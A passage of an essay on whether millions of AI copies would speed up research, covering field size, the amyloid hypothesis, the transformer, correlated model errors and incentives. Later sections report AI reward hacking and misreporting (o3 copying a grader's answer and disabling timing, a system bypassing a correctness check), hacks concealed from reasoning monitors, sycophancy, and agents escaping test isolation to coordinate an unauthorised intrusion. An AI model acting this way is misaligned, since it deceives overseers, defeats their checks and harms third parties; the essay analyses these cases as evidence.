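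The citation data fit these predictions. When a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, the ranking of its 50 most-cited papers correlates at only 0.25 with the next year's ranking. At 100,000 papers a year the correlation is 0.74, so the same papers stay near the top. Chu and Evans also measured disruption, which is positive when later papers tend to cite a paper without citing the older work it built on. About 49% of papers score positive in a field that publishes 1,000 a year, compared with 13% in a field that publishes 100,000.

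The number of highly disruptive papers can rise even as their share falls. The proportion of papers with a disruption score in the top 5% drops from 8.8% to 0.6% between the two field sizes, but their number rises from about 88 a year to about 600. Taken at face value, a hundred times as many papers yield seven times as many highly disruptive ones, which is a small gain for so much extra work but is not stagnation.

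The figures may also exaggerate the harm. In their *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans consider that small, new fields may try many ideas, settle on a fruitful one and then grow because of it, in which case a stable list of famous papers would be a sign of success. Field size still had a significant effect after they allowed for the passage of time, but they could not rule out other causes. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) point out in *The Disruption Index Is Biased by Citation Inflation* that reference lists have grown longer, which biases the disruption measure. A later paper is now more likely to cite something on a given paper's reference list, and this lowers the given paper's score even if its ideas are just as new.

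In *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery* (2015), Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues tried to estimate how much cautious choices slow discovery. They used 30 years of biomedical papers and patents to build a network in which each point is a molecule or other scientific entity and each link is a published relationship between two of them. In this model, an experiment is an attempt to find a new link. A molecule's importance is measured by how many links it already has, and the difficulty of connecting two molecules by the distance between them. Scientists mostly looked for new links near already prominent molecules, and they became more conservative over time.

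Rzhetsky and colleagues then simulated thousands of other strategies on a sample of the network. The scientists' actual strategy worked well while there was little to build on. In a mature network, riskier strategies uncovered the links much faster. Publishing failed experiments also sped up discovery, because other researchers then didn't repeat them. But the simulation scores strategies on finding links, and most links are of little importance. It shows that researchers could have mapped the chemistry with fewer experiments, but not how many important drugs or theories they missed.

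### Eminent scientists and the cost of moving

Leading scientists can keep others out of a field without trying to. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) draws on a sample of 12,935 elite American life scientists, 452 of whom died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. It compares 3,076 narrow subfields in which those 452 had recently published with 31,142 similar subfields whose elite scientists were still alive.

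After a star scientist's death, papers in the subfield by the star's past co-authors fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Within five years the increase had made up for the loss. The number of newcomers' papers among the most-cited 1% rose by about 38%, while the number in the less-cited half hardly changed. Most of the new authors were people from other fields, not the star's old rivals, and they drew on different literature.

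Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had used their influence over grants or journals to shut people out. The prospect of challenging someone so eminent seems to have been enough to deter outsiders. Even after a star died, fewer outsiders entered subfields where the star's close collaborators could limit access to funding or publication.

Science as a whole gains less than the subfield does, because researchers who move into a subfield after its star scientist dies do less work elsewhere. The newcomers worked on the subfield's main topics using newer ideas, and they generally did not overturn its accepted views. The study is therefore good evidence that fields change direction too late, but weak evidence that they spend decades on false theories.

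Changing direction is expensive too. The NIH sometimes sets aside $2–3 million for projects on a narrow topic, such as childhood brain tumours. *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers, 2019) uses scientists' decisions about whether to compete for this money to estimate how much funding it takes to redirect them. It estimates that they would need to expect about $4 million to take on a project 30% different from their previous work, more than any common NIH grant provides. Myers also compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated budget limits. Winners moved towards the NIH's chosen topic, but the effect faded after four to five years.

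Scientists with high switching costs may still be working on the right subject. Someone who has spent 15 years learning to study one protein may do more good by continuing than by starting again. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Myers also finds that more productive scientists tend to pursue the targeted grants, and this may outweigh the extra cost. But if scientists do learn that their field has gone wrong, those best qualified to say so also have the most to lose by changing subjects.

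### Alzheimer's disease and the amyloid hypothesis

Critics of scientific fashion cite Alzheimer's research more often than any other case. The brains of people with the disease contain plaques, which are clumps of a protein fragment called amyloid-beta, and tangles of another protein, tau. In 1992 John Hardy and Gerald Higgins proposed in *Alzheimer's Disease: The Amyloid Cascade Hypothesis* that a build-up of amyloid starts the disease and leads to the tangles, the death of nerve cells and the dementia.

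They had good reasons. People with Down's syndrome have an extra copy of the gene for the protein that amyloid forms from, and they usually develop plaques by middle age. Some families with an inherited, early form of Alzheimer's have mutations in the same gene. The genetic case became stronger in 2012, when Jonsson and colleagues reported in *A mutation in APP protects against Alzheimer's disease and age-related cognitive decline* that a rare Icelandic variant of the gene reduces amyloid production and makes Alzheimer's less likely.

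But for two decades the drugs failed. Eli Lilly stopped its trials of semagacestat in 2010 after patients on the drug did worse than those on a placebo. Bapineuzumab failed in 2012, solanezumab in 2012 and again in 2016, and verubecestat in 2017.

Critics say the field had become locked into the amyloid hypothesis. For STAT's *The maddening saga of how an Alzheimer's "cabal" thwarted progress toward a cure for decades* (2019), the journalist Sharon Begley conducted more than two dozen interviews with scientists who had pursued other ideas. They said that journals rejected their papers, reviewers turned down their grant applications and companies declined to invest, and they blamed a small group of influential amyloid researchers. This testimony is hard to weigh because reviewers reject most grant applications on every subject, and applicants seldom think they deserved rejection. Still, so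 many similar accounts are difficult to dismiss, and they describe more active obstruction than Azoulay and colleagues found across the life sciences.

At least one influential result was also unreliable. In 2024 *Nature* retracted a 2006 paper that linked one form of amyloid to memory loss in rats, because its figures showed signs of manipulation. The hypothesis rests mostly on genetics, and that paper was never its main support, so the retraction does not explain the failed trials.

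The best defence of amyloid research came from later antibodies that remove plaques much more thoroughly. Van Dyck and colleagues (2023), in *Lecanemab in Early Alzheimer's Disease*, gave either lecanemab or a placebo to 1,795 people with early disease for 18 months. On an 18-point scale of impairment, the placebo group worsened by 1.66 points and the lecanemab group by 1.21, or 27% less. If decline is roughly steady, patients on lecanemab worsened as much in 18 months as patients on the placebo did in about 13. Sims and colleagues (2023), in *Donanemab in Early Symptomatic Alzheimer Disease*, found a similar benefit from a second antibody, which slowed decline on their main measure by 22% across all patients and by 35% among those with less tau in their brains.

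These trials make it hard to argue that amyloid has nothing to do with the disease, but they don't show that the field invested its effort well. A delay of about five months is small, many doctors doubt that patients would notice it, and both drugs can cause swelling and bleeding in the brain. Critics add that if removing most of the plaque slows the decline by only a quarter, something else must be driving it by that stage. Defenders reply that amyloid starts the process early and tau then spreads without it, so doctors should treat people sooner. The better result in patients with less tau is consistent with that reply, but also with some theories in which amyloid is one of several causes.

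A field's error is avoidable when its members already have the information that would correct it, or could easily get it. By that standard, betting heavily on amyloid in the 1990s was not an avoidable error, because the genetic evidence for it was better than the evidence for any rival hypothesis. Most of the early failures weren't avoidable either. Researchers could not see amyloid in a living brain until about 2004, so they could not check beforehand that every patient had it, or confirm that a drug was clearing it. Scans of some participants in the bapineuzumab trials showed that about a third of those without the main genetic risk factor had little amyloid. Companies could perhaps have screened patients sooner, but nobody could have known by reasoning alone that drugs would have to remove so much plaque, so early, to have any effect.

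The neglect of alternatives looks more avoidable. A small exploratory grant costs far less than a late-stage trial, so a field can keep several unlikely theories alive without abandoning its favourite. The theory that viruses contribute to dementia, for example, struggled for support. *A natural experiment on the effect of herpes zoster vaccination on dementia* (Eyting et al., 2025) used a Welsh rule that offered the shingles vaccine only to people born on or after 2 September 1933. People born just before and just after that date should otherwise have been alike, and comparing them showed that vaccination reduced new dementia diagnoses by about a fifth over seven years. The vaccine may work through the immune system rather than by stopping a virus, and a 2025 trial of an antiviral drug in patients with early Alzheimer's found no benefit. But the subject deserved more attention than it got.

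### The transformer

AI research has had delays too, even though its experiments take days or weeks, not years. Translation networks used to read a sentence one word at a time and carry a running summary forward, so no step could start until the one before had finished. In 2014 Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio added attention, which lets a network use any word in the source sentence directly. Three years later, the Google paper *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) kept attention but dropped the word-by-word reading, so a network could process all the words of a training text at once. The resulting neural-network design, the transformer, is behind most large language models.

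In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports an argument that the AI researcher Sholto Douglas made in their conversations, that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Before 2017, many researchers had identified attention as a way to spread training across parallel hardware and to pass information over longer sequences. Patel takes this as a sign that much progress in AI comes from persistence and from connecting ideas in neighbouring areas, and he thinks current AI systems are unusually good at both.

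The hardware of 2015 was good enough to train a transformer. Vaswani and colleagues trained their smaller model in 12 hours on eight graphics chips. By their estimates, a good chip from 2015 ran at about 60% of the speed of theirs, so the same run would have taken less than a day. But the transformer also depends on two techniques that make deep networks easier to train, and neither had been published by mid-2015, two years before the transformer. Researchers published residual connections in December 2015 and layer normalisation in July 2016. Someone working in mid-2015 would have had to invent both or find substitutes. It is therefore easier to defend the claim that the transformer came about one year late than the claim that it came two years late.

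Hindsight also makes the path look more obvious than it was. *You Could've Invented Transformers*, a proposal on the writer Gwern's website, calls for a tutorial that would rebuild the transformer logically, starting from very simple language models. Such a tutorial could make every step look natural, but a researcher in 2015 would have faced many natural next steps, most of them unproductive, with no way to know which few to combine.

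Even on Douglas's figures, the delay was two years, compared with the three decades between the amyloid hypothesis and the first large trial of lecanemab. Fast feedback probably explains much of the difference. Infoproc's *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), a blog post that calls Chu and Evans's hypothesis "very plausible", makes an exception for new tools that a single laboratory can easily validate, such as deep learning and the gene-editing method CRISPR. The transformer spread in the same way. Its inventors did not have to persuade a generation of sceptics, because other groups could train one and see that it worked.

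### Would copies go wrong together?

Copies of an AI model might be even more prone than people to go wrong as a group. They have the same weights, and they learned what a promising idea looks like from the same literature, including its fashions. Alzheimer's researchers disagree about a good deal, but if a million copies of one model were asked which theory of the disease to pursue, nearly all of them might name the same one.

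*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence of such sameness. The researchers gave language models open-ended requests with many good answers, and sampled 50 answers to each request from every model, using settings that encourage variety. In 79% of cases, the answers from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Different models also gave similar answers. When 25 of them wrote metaphors about time, the answers fell into two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

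Writing a metaphor about time is very different from planning research, and nobody had told the models to avoid the obvious answer. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) tested research ideas more directly in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* They had a model generate 4,000 ideas for each of several topics in language research, and only about 200 per topic were not duplicates. But experts who compared a selection of the model's ideas with other experts' ideas, without knowing which were which, rated the model's as more novel. So a model can repeat itself constantly and still suggest ideas that people in the field had not. Newer models may also be more varied than the ones in these two studies.

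It would be worse for models to share mistakes than to share metaphors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. In one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that erred at random would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Part of the overlap comes from the questions, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and human experts would fall for many of the same ones. Still, using a second company's model to check the first would catch fewer errors than it would if their mistakes were independent.

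By a standard formula, if every pair of judgements has correlation ρ, the average of N judgements is only as informative as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.2, ten AI copies are equivalent to about 3.6 independent experts, and a million to about five. Nobody has measured ρ for AI judgements about research directions, but unless it is extremely small, polling a million copies about which theory is right is hardly better than polling a hundred.

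There is some evidence that AI already narrows what human scientists study. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI-assisted research covered a range of topics about 5% smaller, and the scientists working on it engaged with one another 22% less. Hao and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that AI draws people towards questions that already have plenty of data. However, the narrowing is slight, and in most of these papers people chose the question and used AI as a tool, so the study provides little evidence about what AI copies would choose.

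The sociologist James Evans, who also worked on the studies of crowded fields and chemical networks, argues in *A crowded frontier* that new results now circulate so quickly that scientists crowd the same frontier and imagine the same combinations of ideas. Copies of an AI could share results even faster. If Zollman's model is a good guide, an operator might do better to keep some teams of copies from seeing one another's early findings. That would be hard to arrange among human scientists who want to read everything.

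The main reply is that copies do not have to choose for themselves what to work on. Aschenbrenner thinks academic AI researchers mostly worked on the wrong things. That is reassuring about copies only if someone can direct them better. Suppose a problem has ten possible approaches. The favourite has a 30% chance of working and each of the others has a 10% chance. If all the copies pursue the favourite, the chance of success is 30%. If the operator assigns a team to each approach, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7 × 0.9⁹, or about 73%, provided that each team has enough resources and the approaches succeed or fail independently. A human field could divide its effort in the same way, but it would have to find people willing to spend years on a theory that will probably fail, whereas a copy can work on a theory without believing in it.

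Copies of an AI are also cheaper to redirect. A copy that has spent a month on a failing theory has no laboratory, students or reputation to protect, and the operator can replace it with a fresh copy that has read only the results. This would remove much of the $4 million cost of redirecting a biologist, although new experiments might still need new equipment.

Neither advantage helps if no one has thought of the right theory, because an operator can't assign copies to it. If all the copies share a blind spot, adding more of them won't fill the gap. People from outside the field could fill some of these gaps, as they did in the subfields whose star scientists had died. Models trained on different data could too, if they turn out to differ enough.

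Dropping an approach easily can do harm as well as good. Researchers gave up the bacterial theory of ulcers too soon. An operator who closed down every approach after ten years of failure would have ended work on amyloid before it led to lecanemab. Somebody still has to judge when a theory has failed, and another copy of the same model may share the bias that led the others to pick the theory.

In some subjects a computer can judge the ideas. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system for some mathematical problems. A language model writes programs that attempt a solution, and a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection, improves them. Because the computer can score each attempt, the search doesn't rely on the language model to pick the best idea. Nobody can score a theory of Alzheimer's disease that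 way. A team of copies with an excellent new drug would still have to wait 18 months or more to see whether patients declined more slowly.

AI research is closer to the mathematical case. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, points out that researchers can measure how well a model predicts text it has not seen before, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. A commenter, Cindy Wu, had objected that most of the difficulty is in defining a measure that AI systems cannot exploit. Even a good measure can mislead, because a new design often does worse at first than one that people have spent years refining. Copies that followed the score too closely might have kept improving the word-by-word translation networks of 2015 instead of trying new designs.

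In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) expects AI to become superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to train large models. Lambert thinks this will make experiments far easier, but doubts that it will make the models "dramatically different in nature". The history of the transformer gives some reason to think otherwise. The transformer was a major change in design, yet its inventors built it largely from parts that other people had already published, and easy experiments are a good way to find out which parts work together.

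## Would AI copies lack the motives that hold people back?

In his 2017 reply to Chollet for MIRI, Yudkowsky blamed the steady pace of recent science on "human bureaucracies shooting themselves in the foot" and said he would not expect this inside "a single unified agent". On this view, the world's gifted people have achieved only modest results mostly because of careers, committees and funding rules, which need not apply to copies of an AI. If he is right, the objection fails at its fourth premise, that the same limits would hold back copies.

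### Workers without careers

An AI copy needs no salary, so it will not leave research for a job at a bank. It can work for ten years without a result because it has no tenure to win. It also gains nothing from credit, so it has no reason to hide a finding from colleagues or rush out a poor one to publish first. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment*, compare such a workforce to an island of millions of geniuses who are expert in all computer work, never stop working and willingly accept modest wages.

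The biggest gain might come from assigning copies to problems. In the illustrative funnel, only about a hundred of the eight million gifted people ended up working on each of 300 hard problems. Every copy already has a researcher's training and none can choose another career, so an operator with eight million copies could put nearly 27,000 on each problem.

An operator can also take risks that would ruin a person's career. Suppose a mathematician who spends ten years on a problem has a 5% chance of solving it and otherwise ends up with nothing. An operator who assigns copies to 100 such problems can expect about five solutions, and the chance of getting none is 0.6% if the problems succeed or fail independently. Funding agencies already spread their risks this way, but the scientists they fund can't, because each has only one career.

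Copies should also find it easier to share what they learn. In simulations by Rzhetsky and colleagues, publishing failed experiments sped up discovery, but scientists get little credit for publishing them. Copies could record every failure in a file that all of them read. Yudkowsky adds that a machine could copy what another machine knows, while every newborn human starts from scratch.

*Organizing Intelligence*, a Google DeepMind paper (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), gives three reasons why human organisations become less efficient as they grow. People have limited attention and memory, they lose information when they hand work over, and they have their own careers to think about. Copies of one model might avoid all of this, because they can pass on their complete working state and pursue a common objective. But the paper also cites evidence that today's AI teams coordinate badly, so having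 no career concerns has not been enough to make them work well together.

The argument is convincing about salaries and tenure, but removing those concerns may not help much by itself. The Hughes appointments at most doubled the number of top papers that already successful scientists wrote. The larger gain, from assigning millions of copies to chosen problems, depends on how much the 27,000th worker on a problem adds.

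Yudkowsky's remark is also about a unified agent, and a million copies may not act as one. He writes that it matters little whether a system consists of a hundred agents or one, as long as it behaves coherently. A company can easily start a million copies with the same weights, but identical weights do not guarantee that the copies will pursue the goal the company intended.

### Copies of people

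Copying a worker does not necessarily remove the worker's motives. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagines that human-level AI will arrive as brain emulations, or "ems", which are computer simulations of particular people's brains. In his scenario, employers usually copy whole teams of ems together, and most copies are deleted after one short task. The ems still have human motives, and they work most of the time because they earn barely enough to survive.

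Hanson expects the whole em economy to descend from a few hundred to perhaps a thousand people, most of them chosen for their productivity. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* explains that the copies of each person would form a clan with billions or even trillions of members, and that the clans would compete. Billions of workers could therefore share one person's values and still face competition from other clans.

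The economist Bryan Caplan asked in an Econlib post (2016) why anyone would copy people with ordinary ambitions. Employers would need so few originals that they could pick "humble workaholics" who have little personal life and serve without complaint. In another Econlib post (2016), he concluded that ems selected this way would differ only modestly from other kinds of AI.

Caplan's point applies even more strongly to AI models, since a developer can train a model towards whatever behaviour it prefers rather than having to find a selfless person to copy. But employers and developers can select only for what they observe. An employer who wanted selfless workers would also get some who were good at seeming selfless. Similarly, training a model to succeed at tasks may produce one that is good at seeming to succeed.

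### What training rewards

A language model first learns to predict text, most of it written by people. Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is a proxy for good work. A university that rewards papers leads scientists to neglect hard problems, as in the multitask model, but training goes further because it shapes the AI's habits as well as setting its rewards.

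A flawed proxy can lead to reward hacking, in which an AI scores well without doing what the developers wanted the score to measure. In June 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had cheated in about 30% of its attempts at a set of AI research tasks. In one task, which called for faster code, o3 looked up the answer the grading program had already computed, returned it as its own and disabled a step needed for accurate timing. It cheated in fewer than 1% of attempts on a broader set of software tasks. One likely reason for the difference is that o3 could see the scoring code in the research tasks.

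Reward hacking can mislead the people running the research. In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced a system that wrote code for graphics chips, and reported that it made many operations 10 to 100 times faster. Outside users soon found faults in the code, and Sakana acknowledged that the system had bypassed the check for correct results. Models can also judge their own work poorly. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that they preferred their own output to better work by people.

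Newer models cheat less, but they still cheat. One standard test gives a model coding problems that have no honest solution. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's published results, reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, cheated on 37.5% of such problems, compared with 45% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. When the instructions told the models not to cheat, the rates fell to 20% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6. On impossible tasks in a computer's graphical interface, the same kind of instruction cut Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6 cheated more often with the instruction (31.6%) than without it (24%). These tests tempt models on purpose, so the rates are weak evidence of how often the models cheat in ordinary work.

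Penalizing a model for cheating can make the cheating harder to detect. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets developers look for signs of cheating. In a small, non-production training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent during the run, but features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden from the training process, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before.

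If the 26% increase is in the number of hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start of the run there were 126 at the end. Silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from 89 to 80. Anyone judging the run by the words the model used would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

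Even a modest rate of cheating matters a lot when honest success is rare. Suppose copies make 10,000 attempts at a problem, and 1% succeed honestly while 5% fool the grader. The operator receives 600 apparent solutions, of which 100 are real. A checker that catches 99% of the fakes would leave only five, so 95% of the remaining solutions would be real. But if copies solved a problem honestly only once in 10,000 attempts and cheated just as often, the same checker would leave one real solution for every five fakes, and running more copies would not improve that ratio.

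If a developer finds a hack, repairs the grader and retrains the model, it can correct every copy at once, which a university cannot do with its faculty. Until then, every copy has the same bad habit, and a copy that checks the others' work may accept the same hack.

### Who decides what the copies work on?

Even perfectly obedient copies would work for owners who have human motives. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's *Genius on Demand* (2025) models mathematically how a manager would divide questions among workers, first when geniuses are scarce and then when AI makes them abundant. The questions lie along a line from 0 to 1, and people already know the answer to the one in the middle. A routine worker can only extrapolate from that answer, and at a distance d from it produces a value of 1 − d/q, or zero once d reaches q. A genius works out a new answer at a cost of ηd², and so produces 1 − ηd².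 An AI genius produces 1 − η_AI d², where η_AI is at least as large as η because AI may be less efficient than the best people.

The table shows the values if q is 0.25, η is 1.6 and η_AI is 3.2, figures chosen only for illustration.

| Distance from existing knowledge | Routine worker | Human genius | AI genius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

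A manager with only a few human geniuses should put them where they add the most over a routine worker, which is at a distance of 0.25, the point where routine workers become useless. A genius adds 0.90 there, compared with 0.38 at 0.10 and 0.60 at the far edge. The most distant questions go unanswered. With an unlimited supply of AI geniuses, the manager can get every question answered. The human geniuses then move to the far edge, where their lead over AI is widest, and AI eventually takes over the routine work too.

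An abundance of AI geniuses therefore removes much of the need to choose between questions, which supports the case for rapid progress. But the manager in the model maximises the total value of the answers and can use as many geniuses as the questions require. A real company keeps only part of the value it creates and has a limited number of chips, so it will tend to put the most profitable questions first. For example, a drug company with a million copies would still have a reason to prefer short trials, because its patents would still expire. The model also leaves out discoveries that build on earlier ones. Its geniuses always find the exact answer, use it once and add nothing to what other people know, so the model cannot be used to estimate how fast knowledge would grow.

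AI companies spend a large share of their resources on making better AI. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and training and the rest on serving customers. Google reports that it is automating parts of AI research and development, though people remain involved. Companies also assign copies to problems outside AI, and Imas and colleagues mention thousands of agents working in parallel on open problems in mathematics. Mathematics attracts companies because a computer can check the answers and a famous proof brings publicity.

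These priorities are discouraging for anyone who hopes that copies will soon work on neglected diseases, but they do little to support the objection. A fast takeoff requires rapid progress in AI research, which the owners of the copies want most. High pay drew many gifted people out of research and into law or finance, but AI companies hoping for profit will assign their copies to AI research.

Rivalry would continue between companies, much as it does between Hanson's clans. If five equally large companies kept all their results secret and each repeated everything the others did, four-fifths of their effort would be wasted, but that share wouldn't grow as each company added copies. Competition may do more harm by encouraging haste, as it did among teams racing to publish protein structures. A company afraid of falling behind has a reason to trust a good score without checking how its copies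 achieved it.

Outside the AI companies, copies would have to get their ideas through the bureaucracies that Yudkowsky complained about. Wladawsky-Berger (2026), summarising work by Agrawal and Gans, writes that genius-level AI may at first exceed what businesses can use. A persuasive proposal can fail because of poor data or the way people behave, so businesses will need pilots and audits to learn what works. Those steps would slow a hospital or a manufacturer much more than a laboratory testing a new way to train a model.

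### Curiosity and defiance

Some human motives help discovery. Mario Capecchi won a Nobel Prize for a project that reviewers had told him to drop. An AI copy that only followed instructions would have dropped it. His case shows that an obedient workforce depends on the judgement of whoever gives the orders. It does not prove that defying reviewers usually succeeds, because nobody has counted the scientists who did so and failed.

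In his 2025 essay *The Einstein AI model*, Thomas Wolf, co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argues that current methods will produce "yes-men on servers" instead of Amodei's country of geniuses. Wolf was a straight-A student who went on to a doctorate and found that he was a mediocre researcher. He could answer questions, but he struggled to doubt what he had learned or to invent anything that wasn't already in a book. He thinks most scientific progress comes from one or two breakthroughs a year in which someone challenges accepted ideas, as Copernicus did by proposing that the Earth orbits the Sun. But AI developers mostly want compliant assistants, and they test their models on hard questions with known answers.

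Wolf's historical examples are weaker than they look. Einstein did fail his first entrance examination for the polytechnic in Zurich, but he was only 16 and did well in mathematics and physics. Biologists noticed the CRISPR DNA pattern in 1987, proposed its role in bacterial immunity in 2005 and turned it into a gene-editing tool in 2012. Wolf writes that they had regarded it as an immune system since the 1980s and took 25 years to see that it could edit genes, but the delay after they understood its role was about seven years. Olympiad medallists with higher scores also went on to do better research, which counts against Wolf's view. Skill at answering set questions seems to go with originality among people, though it may not among machines.

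One of Wolf's claims, that language models had not produced new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts, is now out of date. By November 2026, Patel could take it for granted that AI was solving Millennium Prize problems, the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar questions. Wolf's main argument still holds, because people had posed those questions. He had already given a similar answer to readers who brought up "move 37", a startling move that DeepMind's AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He regards the move as a brilliant answer to a question set by the rules of Go. He told Fortune (2025) that inventing such a complex game is the bigger challenge.

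Much progress does not require new questions. People already know that they want a cure for Alzheimer's disease or a model that learns from less data. An operator can also tell copies to doubt the textbooks. Wolf admires the courage it took to assume that the speed of light is the same for every observer, but a copy has no reputation to lose, so it needs no courage. It does need the judgement to tell which of a thousand accepted ideas is worth doubting. Quick, inexpensive tests could replace that judgement, but it would still be scarce where tests are slow or expensive.

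The worry about yes-men has better support. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often rate agreement highly, so a company that wants satisfied customers can end up training its models to defer to them. A research assistant with that habit would be least useful when the lead scientist was wrong.

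Wolf proposes testing models on a recent discovery they have not read about, to see whether they ask the right questions. Patel suggests measuring how quickly an AI that had read only texts written before 1700 could work out general relativity. If developers can measure originality, they may be able to train for it. But far less text survives from before 1700 than modern models learn from, and history contains too few great discoveries to provide thousands of training tasks. Developers would probably have to use smaller discoveries and hope that the skill carries over to larger ones.

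### Aims of their own

Copies might also pursue aims other than their assigned tasks. Imas and colleagues describe a July 2026 case in which about 1,200 agents took cybersecurity tests, supposedly in isolation from one another. The agents found a shared store of software packages and used it as a message board. They posted about 70,000 messages, centred on false beliefs about how the tests would be graded, and 700 of them then joined an unauthorised intrusion into Hugging Face's systems. The agents shared information freely and cooperated on a large scale, as the no-motives argument predicts, but not on the work their operators had given them.

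Their interest in the grading suggests that they were still trying to score well, so this looks more like reward hacking than independent ambition. Evidence of lasting private aims is weaker. *Reward Hacking* reports no sign of unexpected coherent goals in Claude Mythos Preview. Dragan and Popa write that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, although in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training. These results are mildly reassuring, but a model could behave well because it realised it was being tested. Models that learn to cheat in training can also develop worse behaviour, including attempts at sabotage.

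Private aims would not necessarily slow a takeoff. A copy that cared about something other than its task might do poor research or hold back its best ideas, but it might also work hard on AI research because more capable systems would serve its own ends. Caution among the owners would slow a takeoff more reliably. After an incident like the one in July, a company may isolate its copies, watch their messages and have people check their results, which would reduce the free sharing that made copies attractive.

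### Which distortions remain?

| What distorts human research | What happens with AI copies |
|---|---|
| Better pay outside research | Disappears |
| Fear of a failed project | Mostly disappears, because the operator can spread the risk |
| Secrecy and haste to win credit | Disappears among one company's copies but persists between companies |
| Work aimed at a proxy | Changes form, from counting papers to chasing training scores |
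| Deference to prevailing opinion | Changes form, from protecting a career to pleasing whoever rates the answers |
| Neglect of unprofitable questions | Persists, because owners choose the work |

The remaining distortions do the least damage on verifiable tasks, where anyone can check the result easily and reliably. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, so a copy cannot pass off a false proof by writing it persuasively, and a correct proof is just as useful if the copy wrote it only to get a high score. Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. By contrast, a persuasive error about Alzheimer's disease could attract more copies and money for years before a trial exposed it.

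AI research is partly verifiable, and Patel points out that real advances tend to improve results on many different measures, which makes cheating harder. The transformer was built for translation but turned out to be good at generating text and images, and methods researchers first developed on school mathematics and simple coding later helped models reason about other subjects. A trick that exploits a flaw in one test is unlikely to raise scores on twenty unrelated ones, so a developer can expose many hacks by trying a new design on tasks the copies never saw.

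That safeguard is weaker for qualities that no good test measures, such as a sense of which questions matter or a willingness to report failure. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, than better designs did. Most of the gains from data came from better ways to filter text and generate it artificially. Copies could probably do much of that work where a score shows which data help, but developers would still need people who can recognise good scientific judgement to choose the data that teach it.

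## How much does each added researcher or copy contribute?

An operator with eight million copies could put nearly 27,000 of them on each of 300 hard problems, but the 27,000th worker on a problem will surely add less than the first did. If the last few thousand add almost nothing, a million copies might accomplish only as much as a few hundred good researchers, and the slow progress of the world's gifted people would be a fair guide to what AI can do. Economists have a standard equation for how research output changes with the number of researchers, and some evidence about what values to use in it.

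### The idea production function

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995. It makes the growth rate of technology proportional to R^λ × A^(−β), where R is research effort and A is the level of technology, which could be the number of transistors on a chip or the amount of work an AI model does per unit of computing. The lower the exponent λ (lambda), the heavier the parallel penalty. If λ is 1, there is no penalty, and twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Ord uses the economists' nicknames for the two effects, "stepping on toes" and "fishing out".

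The table shows how much faster progress becomes when research effort rises and the level of technology has not yet had time to change.

| Increase in researchers | λ = 1 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 10 | 5.6 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000-fold | 1,000 | 178 | 32 | 7.9 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 1,000,000 | 31,600 | 1,000 | 63 |

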